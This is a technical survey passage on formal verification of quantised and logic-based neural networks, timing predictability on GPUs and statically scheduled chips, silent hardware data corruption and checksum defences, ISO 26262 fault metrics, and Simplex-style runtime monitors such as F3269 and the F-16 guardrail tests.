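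A quantised network can store each value as a whole number of small steps, such as eighths. Addition is then exact in any order, as long as no total is too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention this kind of arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold on real machines. In bit-exact verification, a tool translates every addition, rounding rule and overflow rule into logic on individual bits, and a solver then searches for an input that breaks the property.

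The tool has to verify the quantised version itself, because quantisation can make a true property false. Suppose that a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a weight of 0.33, and that the result must not exceed 0.35:

| Bits after the binary point | Stored weight | Largest output | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.328 | 0.328 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | No |
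| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

The property holds with two bits, fails with three and holds again with eight, so a proof for one format does not carry over to another. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found that narrow formats can work but need checking before deployment, and that results usually stop changing once the format is wide enough. Its tests included a standard benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with about 13,000 parameters.

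Whether quantisation makes verification harder in theory depends on how the problem is defined. For ordinary networks the problem is *NP-complete*. A tool can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, quickly. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) showed that verifying quantised networks can be *PSPACE-hard*, which researchers believe is harder still. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer argue in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that many readers misunderstood this result. They found that the problem stays NP-complete if the chip's precision is fixed in advance. PSPACE-hardness applies when the precision is part of the problem and the property concerns individual bits. The designer of an 8-bit camera chip therefore faces the same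 worst case as with an ordinary network, though verification time can still vary enormously between networks.

### The sizes that tools can handle

An annual competition is the best guide to what verification can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks ranging from 275 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

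Training a network with verification in mind makes its properties easier to prove but can reduce its accuracy. The organisers describe image classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN tried to verify each classifier on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

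| Test images | Permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool made 955 such errors because of a late bug, and the winner made one. The true count may be higher, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. To allow for rounding, the organisers award points for a counterexample whose output misses the threshold by no more than 0.0001, but they don't treat it as evidence against a rival's proof. They acknowledge that the verdict in such close cases depends on the software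 that runs the network.

A carmaker could rely less on these tools by requiring each one to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A test laboratory could then verify the result without trusting the carmaker's tool. The competition's organisers call such proofs a long-term goal, and researchers have already produced them for binary networks.

### Networks built from logic

A *binary network* limits every weight to +1 or −1 and every neuron's output to 0 or 1, so its arithmetic has no fractions and no rounding errors. For example, a neuron that switches on when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 1 does so exactly when at least two of three statements are true: x₁ is 1, x₂ is 1, and x₃ is 0. An engineer can turn the whole network into statements like these and give them to a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The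 formula describes an input that breaks the property, so if the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, tested this approach on 960 questions about whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer. They could in 835 cases. The solver proved the network robust in the other 125, and a separate checker, itself formally verified down to its machine code, confirmed 124 of those proofs. The best earlier method that produced checkable proofs managed 77. Trying to check the proofs also exposed a bug in the team's solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

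Since so many networks failed, it also helps to know how many inputs cause a failure. A property that fails for three inputs in a trillion may be acceptable where one that fails for 3 per cent is not. Yang and colleagues estimated this number with a method designed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true value at least 80 per cent of the time, and produced checked results for 827 of the 960 questions.

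*Lookup-table networks* replace neurons with small tables of stored outputs. They suit FPGAs, reprogrammable chips built largely from such tables, most often with six one-bit inputs and 64 stored bits. One table can replace several neurons. In *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025), detecting whether two bits differ takes one table with four entries or three ordinary neurons with nine parameters. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) describes a method that stores every possible output of a quantised neuron in a table, so moving the network to the chip loses no accuracy. However, the tables grow quickly with the number of input bits. A neuron with three 2-bit inputs needs 64 entries, while one with six 4-bit inputs needs 16.8 million, so each neuron can have only a few inputs.

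These logic networks can be accurate. *ResoLUT* (2026) reports 95.66 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.69 per cent on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. A smaller version on an FPGA scored 90.04 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 189,000 images a second. But these figures measure only accuracy and speed, and the logic networks with published proofs of their properties are far smaller.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which every neuron is a two-input logic gate, such as AND. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and used personal data to predict, for example, whether someone had a high income. The team wanted to prove that changing only a person's gender or ethnicity would never change a prediction made with more than a certain confidence. Such a proof covers every possible pair of people who differ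 only in that way, whereas most image proofs cover small changes to one photograph. Because the proof compares two people, the solver received two copies of the network, one for each person.

Single checks on two example networks, the larger with 900 gates, took less than 10 seconds. Finding the lowest confidence at which the property held took several checks and exceeded the eight-hour limit for most of the credit-scoring networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Size alone did not reliably predict how hard a network was to verify. On the income data, a 600-gate network with a large final layer was more accurate than a 750-gate network with larger early layers (83.4 against 82.6 per cent), but enlarging the final layer made verification much slower.

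Someone using such a network in the camera unit would also have to verify the circuit that turns pixel brightness into bits. *NeuraLUT-Assemble* (2025) notes that converting inputs this way can add a lot of circuitry.

### From the verified network to the chip

On a conventional accelerator, the compiler may merge operations or reorder additions, so the chip might not compute exactly the network that the tool verified. The *driver*, the software that operates the chip, then has to load the weights correctly and start the calculation. Logic-gate and lookup-table networks require fewer steps between the verified network and the chip's computation, because the network is already a circuit.

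Engineers use *equivalence checking* to prove that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. They connect both descriptions to the same inputs and use a solver to search for an input that makes the outputs differ. If none exists, the two are equivalent. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes such checks as routine when design software turns a chip's written design into logic gates.

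Comparing a neural network with the gates that run it is much newer. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a short program in PyTorch, a common framework for building networks, with a circuit of logic gates. Both multiplied two pairs of 8-bit numbers and added the results. The tool proved them equivalent when the outputs were 8 bits long. With 32-bit outputs, it found that they extended intermediate results to more bits in different ways, a mismatch that did not show up in the 8-bit outputs.

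That is a tiny part of a network, with only 32 input bits, so a computer trying a billion combinations a second could test them all in about four seconds. Zhu and colleagues also proved that two quite different methods of sorting eight 8-bit numbers always agree, which would take centuries to test exhaustively because there are 64 input bits. Their tool is meant for arithmetic, though, and leaves out the control logic that decides what the chip does and when.

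For larger circuits, the proof must be divided into smaller proofs that fit together. *RTLREX* (2026) uses a language model to divide a difficult comparison into parts and formal tools to prove each part. A poor suggestion from the model can therefore waste time but cannot make a false proof pass. One of its circuits adds 13 products and has 830 input bits.

A circuit that matches its specification may still depend on how other components use it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a circuit for multiplying matrices that matched a reference program bit for bit in simulation. The circuit must receive its weights in exactly eight steps per block, and the test software always loaded them that way. If a driver took nine steps, the circuit could produce wrong answers even though it had passed every test.

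| Step | Possible check | What the engineer still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network to quantised network | Verify the quantised version directly | The property covers the dangers that matter |
| Quantised network to chip instructions | Equivalence checks on each compiled operation | The description of each instruction is correct |
| Written chip design to logic gates | Routine equivalence check | The checking software is sound |
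| Weights and settings to the running chip | Compare hashes; verify the driver's loading sequence | No other software can change them afterwards |
| Logic gates to finished chip | Inspect samples | The chip in use matches the samples and has no fault |

### Small networks and narrow properties

Critics can fairly object that formal verification works only for small networks and narrow properties. The competition's 138-million-parameter network is large, but its 18 problems concern changes to pixels in particular photographs. In another benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A carmaker worries about pedestrians in fog or half hidden by a van, and nobody knows how to describe all such images as a set of numbers.

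Verifying the hospital's model is even less feasible. The competition includes mainly small versions of transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two image transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions. Even with unlimited computing power, the hospital would have to define a misleading summary precisely enough for a solver to detect one.

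Supporters reply that a small verified component can guard a large unverified one. The competition includes networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that accept a machine's state as safe or reject it, based on two to six quantities such as position and speed. A tool tries to prove that every state the network accepts is within the safety limits, and that the machine's controller will never take it from an accepted state to a rejected one. The proof covers the machine's whole stated operating range, which makes it far more useful than a proof about one photograph. But it relies on a mathematical model of how the machine moves, so a proof for dry roads may not hold on ice.

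A guard is also limited by its inputs. If the camera unit's guard gets its distances from the same network that missed the pedestrian, it will respond as if the road were empty, even if it has been proven correct. Getting the distances from a separate radar would help. In the hospital, engineers could prove that a simple circuit blocks every dose above the maximum for a patient's weight and kidney function, if those figures come from the hospital's own records. The circuit could not detect whether the model's summary had left out an allergy.

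## Keeping response times and hardware faults within limits

A proof about a network's output holds only if the chip works correctly, and it doesn't cover how long the chip takes. The camera unit has to meet its 50-millisecond limit even when the car's other programs are busy. It also has to cope with hardware faults, some of which change a result without raising an error.

### Why GPU timing varies

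Processors keep recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory on the chip. Fetching data from the cache takes a few clock cycles, while fetching it from main memory can take hundreds. What the cache holds depends on what ran before, so the same calculation can take longer at some times than at others. In chips for cars and robots, the GPU often also shares main memory with ordinary processor cores. *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017) reports tests in which other programs' memory traffic slowed GPU work by up to 230 per cent, enough to make a 20-millisecond calculation take 66 milliseconds. The paper's remedy restricts that traffic while the GPU is working, and it added less than 1 per cent to the GPU programs' running time.

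Programs can also compete for the GPU itself. Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024), in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU*, reduced timing variation on an embedded NVIDIA chip by making GPU operations run one at a time. This lowers throughput, a drawback *DARIS* (2025) notes in an earlier system that ran only one network at a time.

The ordinary processor can also cause delays, because it usually has to start the GPU's work on every frame. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran five image networks 50,000 times each on a workstation. They reserved one processor core for launching the GPU's work and loaded the other cores with disk- and memory-intensive programs. One network had a median time of 0.832 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest. A camera unit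 with that delay would miss its deadline, even though a typical run is 60 times faster than necessary.

Sinha and colleagues then had the GPU check for new images and start each calculation itself, using the CPU only for the initial setup. The gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell to between 9 and 86 microseconds, depending on the network. However, they did not control competition for the GPU's cache and memory bandwidth, so delays could be longer in a car whose GPU is also doing other work.

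Average times can hide such problems. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a network on a GPU took about 10.6 milliseconds on average however busy the CPU was, while a version running on the CPU slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 milliseconds as the load increased. The GPU's steady average does not rule out rare long delays, because one 98-millisecond stall in 50,000 runs would raise it by only 2 microseconds. The CPU version's predictions were no less accurate, so testing only accuracy would have missed the slowdown.

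### Three ways to estimate the slowest case

The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) is the longest that a program can take on given hardware. *Timed Games for Computing Worst-Case Execution-Times* (2010) defines it for a program *p* on hardware *H* as

WCET(*p*, *H*) = the largest value of time(*p*, *d*, *H*) over all possible inputs *d*

Engineers most often estimate a program's worst-case execution time by measurement, according to *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021), because they usually have the hardware or a simulator available. They run the program on many inputs and record the slowest time. That time is not a safe upper limit, because the slowest case may be one that nobody tried. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), ten runs of one network on an NVIDIA chip took between 16.3 and 54.0 milliseconds,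 although the code had no branches that could make one run longer than another. An engineer who saw only the faster runs might have concluded that the network would always meet a 50-millisecond deadline.

A statistical estimate uses the slowest measured times to predict how often even slower ones, too rare to observe, will occur. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 takes more than 40 milliseconds, and that the proportion falls tenfold with every additional 2 milliseconds. Extending that trend gives 1 frame in 100 million above 50 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, that is one late frame in about 926 hours of driving. The prediction holds only if later runs follow the same pattern, and a stall with a different cause, like the 98-millisecond one at NVIDIA, could last much longer than predicted. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026), which studies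 a program that matches sensor scans to a map, describes this method but reports only the slowest times observed.

*Static analysis* calculates an upper limit on a program's running time from the program and a model of the hardware, without running the program. The limit is safe if the model is right, but it can be far too high. If the analysis can't show that data will be in the cache, it has to allow for a slow fetch from main memory. On a simple processor running at a billion cycles a second, a million fetches take 5 milliseconds from a cache that needs 5 cycles for each, and 200 milliseconds from main memory that needs 200.

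Engineers outside the manufacturer usually lack the details needed to build such a model of a commercial GPU. *Formal description of ML models* calls NVIDIA's GPUs black boxes for which it cannot guarantee a worst-case time. Software that manages competition for memory, as in the SAFEXPLAIN project, can narrow the range of times but cannot prove that the longest measured time is the longest possible. Static analysis does work on processors designed for it. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports upper limits of 752 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers and more than 30 seconds with floating-point numbers for a network on Patmos, a research processor running at 50 megahertz. Both are too slow for a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second.

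### Chips that follow a fixed schedule

A designer can instead remove the causes of variation. In a *statically scheduled* accelerator, the compiler decides in advance which operation the chip performs in each clock cycle and when each piece of data moves. The best-known example comes from the American company Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that Groq's design has no caches and doesn't predict or reorder instructions as it runs. If the compiler's schedule for a camera frame took 42 million cycles at a billion cycles a second, every frame would take 42 milliseconds, so nobody would need to estimate the slowest case.

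This design is less flexible because the compiler must schedule every movement of data before the input arrives, so it works best for networks that do the same work on every image. Networks that save time by skipping steps on easy images are a poor fit, because the schedule must still reserve time for those steps. Changing the network requires a new schedule, and other programs can't simply use idle capacity.

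Groq's design also gives up memory capacity. It keeps a model's weights in fast memory on the chip, because external memory has less predictable response times. Each Groq 3 chip holds about 500 megabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for one of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. A model with 31 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each therefore needs about 62 chips.

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) keeps the external memory and builds the schedule around its slowest response. Each core works only from its own local memory, and a separate core moves data in and out at times fixed by the compiler. The design also uses a processor without *timing anomalies*, in which finishing one step sooner makes the whole program take longer. Engineers can therefore add up the worst case for each part and get a safe total. Timing varied very little in tests, but the prototype was slow. Its best version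 took about 729 million cycles to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, or 7.3 seconds at 100 megahertz.

Groq's design has gone much further commercially. NVIDIA obtained the technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that racks of 256 Groq 3 chips were in full production by August 2026, and that the cloud company Nebius was due to start using them later that year. NVIDIA sells the racks to work alongside its GPUs, which process the user's question before the Groq chips generate the answer. *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists two planned successors.

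The testing company Artificial Analysis measured a Groq 3 system at 3,431 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model, about four times the speed of the next-fastest public service. But the Groq system was private and handled one request at a time, while the other services were shared by many users. The camera unit couldn't use a liquid-cooled rack, though a small car chip could follow the same principle. The hospital could use a rack, but the fixed schedule covers only the chips. The hospital's questions would still cross a network and wait behind other requests, so it would get fast answers but no guaranteed response time.

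### Chips that compute wrongly without notice

An answer that arrives on time may still be wrong because of a fault in the chip. Radiation can flip a stored bit without doing lasting damage. Transistors also wear out, and a manufacturing defect may affect only certain calculations at certain temperatures or voltages. *Silent data corruption* occurs when such a fault produces a wrong result and the hardware reports no error.

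Meta (2025) reports that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand, whereas random bit flips historically affected about one in a million. Some devices pass their initial tests and fail only after months of use. Hochschild and colleagues (2021) found a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google. Meta counted devices and Google counted cores, so their figures are only roughly comparable. At Meta's rate, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that at least one of the hospital's 128 accelerators is faulty.

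Large training runs encounter such faults regularly. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 accelerators, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of them to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These counts exclude undetected corruption. Meta explains that a wrong but plausible value can spread through the whole cluster and spoil weeks of training before anyone sees the effect.

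To find faulty machines, Meta runs detailed tests across its fleet every 45 to 60 days. It also runs shorter tests alongside normal work, which cover the fleet within days. A third tool looks for patterns in program errors that point to a particular core. The hospital could ask its hosting company for similar tests. The camera unit could process a few stored images each time it starts and compare the outputs with known answers. If the chip fixes the order of its operations, the outputs would have to match exactly. A unit that passes could still have a defect that appears only with other images or on a hot day.

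### Fault-injection experiments

Because real silent faults are rare and hard to reproduce, researchers often introduce errors deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated part of a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. In each test they fixed one signal permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs and put the outcome in one of four classes:

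- **Benign.** The program's output was still correct.
- **Detected.** The hardware reported an error.
- **Hang.** The program took more than twice its normal time.
- **Silent corruption.** The output was wrong and the hardware reported nothing.

Silent corruption occurred in about 25,000 cases, compared with 28,000 hangs and detected errors. About half of the corrupted values became zeros, often because a fault in the control circuits had stopped a calculation from running. Such faults often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output from the affected part of the GPU, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted less.

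In a real model, the effect depends heavily on which bit changes. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, flipped single bits in an 8-billion-parameter medical model while it answered 43 exam questions that it normally got right. They targeted the 32-bit registers where the chip sums products for the model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Flipping one of the lowest 24 bits never changed the output, while flipping one of the top 8 changed the text in 85 per cent of trials but the chosen answer in only 6 per cent. A hospital that checked only whether the suggested dose had changed would miss most of this corruption, which could include a garbled warning.

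The damage a fault can do depends on the number format. In a floating-point number, the *exponent* sets the scale, so flipping its highest bit in the 32-bit format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Tung and colleagues note that the 16-bit format FP16 limits such jumps because its exponent is smaller, but both it and BF16, another 16-bit format, are more vulnerable to loss of precision because they store fewer digits. Meta adds that quantisation makes corruption more harmful because each bit carries more information.

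Many experiments flip one bit at a time, but fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip errors that Tung and colleagues simulated involved a single bit, and the highest bits flipped least often. A test that flips one random bit may therefore exaggerate how often values become enormous and underestimate how often many values go wrong together. The gate-level simulation is also simplified, because it holds a signal at one value, whereas some real defects come and go with temperature. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) avoided this problem by training on real machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. Wrong values were generally infrequent, but some were wrong by large factors.

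### Defences and their costs

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits with the data. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, or 12.5 per cent, and can correct one wrong bit or detect two. It works well for stored weights, but Napolean and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the arithmetic circuits. If a defective circuit adds 19 and 43 and outputs 70, the memory will store 70 without detecting an error.

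Two cores can check the arithmetic by running the same instructions while a circuit compares their results, an arrangement known as *lockstep*. Tung and colleagues put the cost of two copies at twice that of one, and the cost of three copies at three times. With two copies, the camera unit can detect an error but can't identify which copy is wrong, so it has to repeat the frame or switch to a fallback. With three, it can accept the majority result. Duplicating a small control processor is practical in a car, but duplicating the accelerator takes much more silicon and power.

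Running the calculation twice on one core saves hardware but takes longer, so a 20-millisecond calculation uses 40 of the 50 milliseconds available. It catches a temporary fault but may miss a permanent defect, which can cause the same error both times. Repeating only part of the calculation takes less time but is less thorough. *TrainSDC* (2026), which checks for faults during training partly by repeating one stage of the attention calculation, detected 71 per cent of injected faults in one small language model and 63 per cent in another. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It detected only 41 to 43 per cent of faults that corrupted just 10 values.

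Limits on activation values add even less overhead. If a neuron's output always lies between 0 and 20 in normal use, the chip can replace anything above 20 with 20, which stops a value such as 1.7 × 10³⁸ from overwhelming the rest of the network. Meta uses a related method in training, where it limits the size of weight adjustments. But these limits miss errors that stay within the normal range, such as a 3 that becomes a 7 or a 0. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, only 1 per cent of corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the results that software can most easily recognise as errors.

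### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which a chip can check with little extra computation. For example, multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose columns add up to 62 and 72. The chip can check this result by calculating the same totals another way. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

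If a fault changes 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93. The error must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

| | Correct product | One error | Four errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 19, 22 | 19, 22 | 27, 14 |
| Second row | 43, 50 | 43, 58 | 35, 58 |
| Column sums (expected: 62, 72) | 62, 72 | 62, 80 | 62, 72 |
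| Row sums (expected: 41, 93) | 41, 93 | 41, 101 | 41, 93 |

The check adds proportionally less computation as matrices grow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while checking the columns takes a million, plus some additions. Napolean and colleagues found no measurable slowdown on an H100 when they built the check into the multiplication program. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average slowdown of 8.89 per cent for an earlier program.

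This simple version misses errors that cancel, as in the last column of the table. Napolean and colleagues tested a stronger check that gives each position a random weight, so a fault can't depend on the weights in advance. It detected all 560 error patterns they injected by software. Checking took 11 per cent as long as the multiplication for matrices of 65,536 rows and columns, 49 per cent as long for 16,384, and three times as long for 1,024. The check reduced the medical model's throughput by 30 per cent, mostly because the prototype stopped to synchronise with the host computer after every multiplication it checked.

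The team also found that a checksum test can give wrong results. A simpler checksum appeared to detect 95 per cent of errors that it should have been mathematically unable to detect, because the team's injection tool had spread the errors over several rows, so they no longer cancelled out. After the team corrected the tool, the checksum detected none of the errors.

A chip can compare checksums exactly in whole-number arithmetic, but rounding makes floating-point sums differ slightly even when the chip is healthy. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains that floating-point checks therefore need a threshold large enough to allow for rounding but small enough to catch real faults. A checksum also misses weights that were already wrong when the chip calculated the expected totals, and it doesn't cover the steps between multiplications.

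For language models, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) recommends checking only the multiplications whose output is no larger than their input, and found that this gave high coverage with less work. The camera unit could combine checksums on its multiplications with error-correcting memory for the weights and a lockstep pair of processors to issue the brake command.

### Fault limits in the car safety standard

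The international car safety standard ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and deals with design mistakes mainly through rules for the development process. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers express failure rates in *FIT*, the number of failures per billion hours. Estimates from Texas Instruments (2021) for one of its car-network chips show how the three main metrics work.

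| Metric | What it measures | ASIL D target | Texas Instruments chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | Share of the safety-related failure rate that is harmless or covered by a safety mechanism | At least 99% | 80.75% |
| Latent fault metric | Share of the remaining failure rate in which a fault can't stay hidden until a second one makes it dangerous | At least 90% | 90.37% |
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) | Average rate, over the product's life, of hardware failures that defeat a safety goal | Below 10 FIT | 3.67 FIT |

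*Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* gives the last target as less than one failure per hundred million hours. If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year, a system that barely met this target would fail about four times a year across the fleet.

The Texas Instruments chip has a safety-related failure rate of 19.08 FIT, of which 3.67 could defeat a safety goal, so about 81 per cent is covered. The chip meets the 10 FIT limit for dangerous failures but misses the target for single faults. A carmaker could still use it in an ASIL D system if other components detected enough of its faults. The 10 FIT limit applies to everything involved in the safety goal, so the camera, its chip and the link to the brakes would have to share it.

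Silent corruption alone could use up that allowance. If one camera chip in a thousand developed a dangerous silent fault during 8,000 hours of driving, the rate would be 125 FIT. The defences would have to catch at least 92 per cent of those faults to bring the rate down to 10 FIT, and that would leave nothing for the other components. The one-in-a-thousand figure is Meta's rate for data-centre devices and may be wrong for car chips.

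## Keeping actions within limits with an independent monitor

Even when a chip finishes every calculation correctly and on time, the network it runs can output a dangerous command. A *runtime monitor* guards against this by checking the system as it operates and overriding it when necessary. Engineers then need to prove much less about the network, but they must show that the monitor will act early enough and that its response is safe.

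### Simplex and a rule for the brakes

Many such monitors use an arrangement called *Simplex*. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified backup stands by. The monitor switches to the backup before the machine leaves its *safe set*, the range of conditions from which the backup can still prevent harm. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha applied the idea to aircraft and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

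In the car, the unverified controller is the camera unit's network, which decides when to brake, and the backup is full braking. The monitor uses a separate radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead. It applies the brakes itself if that distance falls to

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + margin

Suppose the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The radar takes 0.05 seconds to deliver a reading, the monitor takes 0.05 seconds to check it and switch, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force. The car covers 8 metres in those 0.4 seconds. It then needs another 25 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is realistic on a dry road. With a margin of 2 metres, the monitor has to act when the car is 35 metres from the lorry. The network should have braked before then, in which case the monitor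 does nothing.

In moving traffic, this rule would make the monitor treat normal driving, such as following another car at the same speed with a gap of 30 metres, as an emergency. The monitor can avoid this by subtracting the 25 metres that the car in front would need to stop, which reduces the minimum gap to 10 metres. That gap is not enough if the car in front stops in less than 25 metres, for example because it hits something. The backup's full braking may also cause a different collision if a lorry is close behind.

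### The aviation practice F3269

The standards organisation ASTM has turned Simplex into a practice for aircraft whose functions, including machine learning, are too complex to certify in the usual way. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) is better known by its number, F3269. Nagarajan and colleagues belonged to the group that revised it, and they describe its main requirements in draft:

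- The monitor, the switch and the backup must all reach the level of assurance that the unverified function would otherwise have needed.
- In every condition where the unverified function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition.
- The monitor shouldn't use unverified data directly. An *input manager* first checks the data, for example by comparing independent measurements.
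- The monitor has to trigger before the aircraft reaches its safety limit, with enough time for the backup to work.

ASTM counts any breach of the safety limit as a failure of the whole arrangement, even if no accident follows.

The coverage requirement would limit the car's speed. If its radar is reliable up to 100 metres, the braking rule works up to about 82 miles per hour on a dry road. On a wet road, where the car can slow by only 5 metres per second each second, it works up to about 66 miles per hour. Above those speeds the monitor would detect a stationary lorry too late, so the carmaker would have to fit a better radar or disable the camera unit's automatic functions. Snow on the radar would remove the coverage altogether.

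F3269 leaves the integration of hardware and software to other standards, so it doesn't specify whether the monitor needs its own chip. That question matters a great deal for the camera unit.

### Flight tests on an F-16

One example in F3269 is a system that prevents crashes into the ground. It tracks the terrain and the aircraft's path, and if it predicts a crash, it levels the wings and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor that takes control more gradually. In September 2024 they flew it on a modified F-16 fighter and completed 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and *g-force*, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and pilot.

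The monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated turn stays within every limit, the aircraft is in its safe set, and the closest approach to a limit gives the remaining margin. The monitor then blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

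The value of λ is e^(−β*h*), where *h* is the margin and β is a setting that the designers choose. When β*h* is 3, the backup contributes 5 per cent of the command. When it is 1, the backup contributes 37 per cent, and at the limit the backup supplies the whole command.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and dive past those limits, and it stayed out of the forbidden airspace. But the measured load exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the monitor's model oversimplified how the aircraft's controls respond. Those overshoots would be failures under F3269's definition if the designers had set the safety limit at the same g-force values. Even if all 14 tests had stayed within every limit, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 19 per cent.

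The team did not count needless interventions, but it found that the monitor began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, so the pilot lost some control earlier than necessary. The aircraft also bobbed near the floor as control passed back and forth. A setting that gave the backup more control would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less authority.

These flights do not show how the monitor would perform if a neural network were flying the aircraft, because a network might make different mistakes from a pilot following a test plan. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) worked out safety requirements for a flight test in which a network would steer an aircraft back into formation while a monitor prevented collisions. The test was hypothetical, and the plan still included a human safety pilot.

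### Minimising trust or building it in

Engineers disagree about how far to rely on the AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two approaches, which most real designs combine. In the *dependability* approach, engineers place as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler components that they understand almost completely. In the *trustworthiness* approach, they try to justify confidence in the AI through its training data, testing and analysis.

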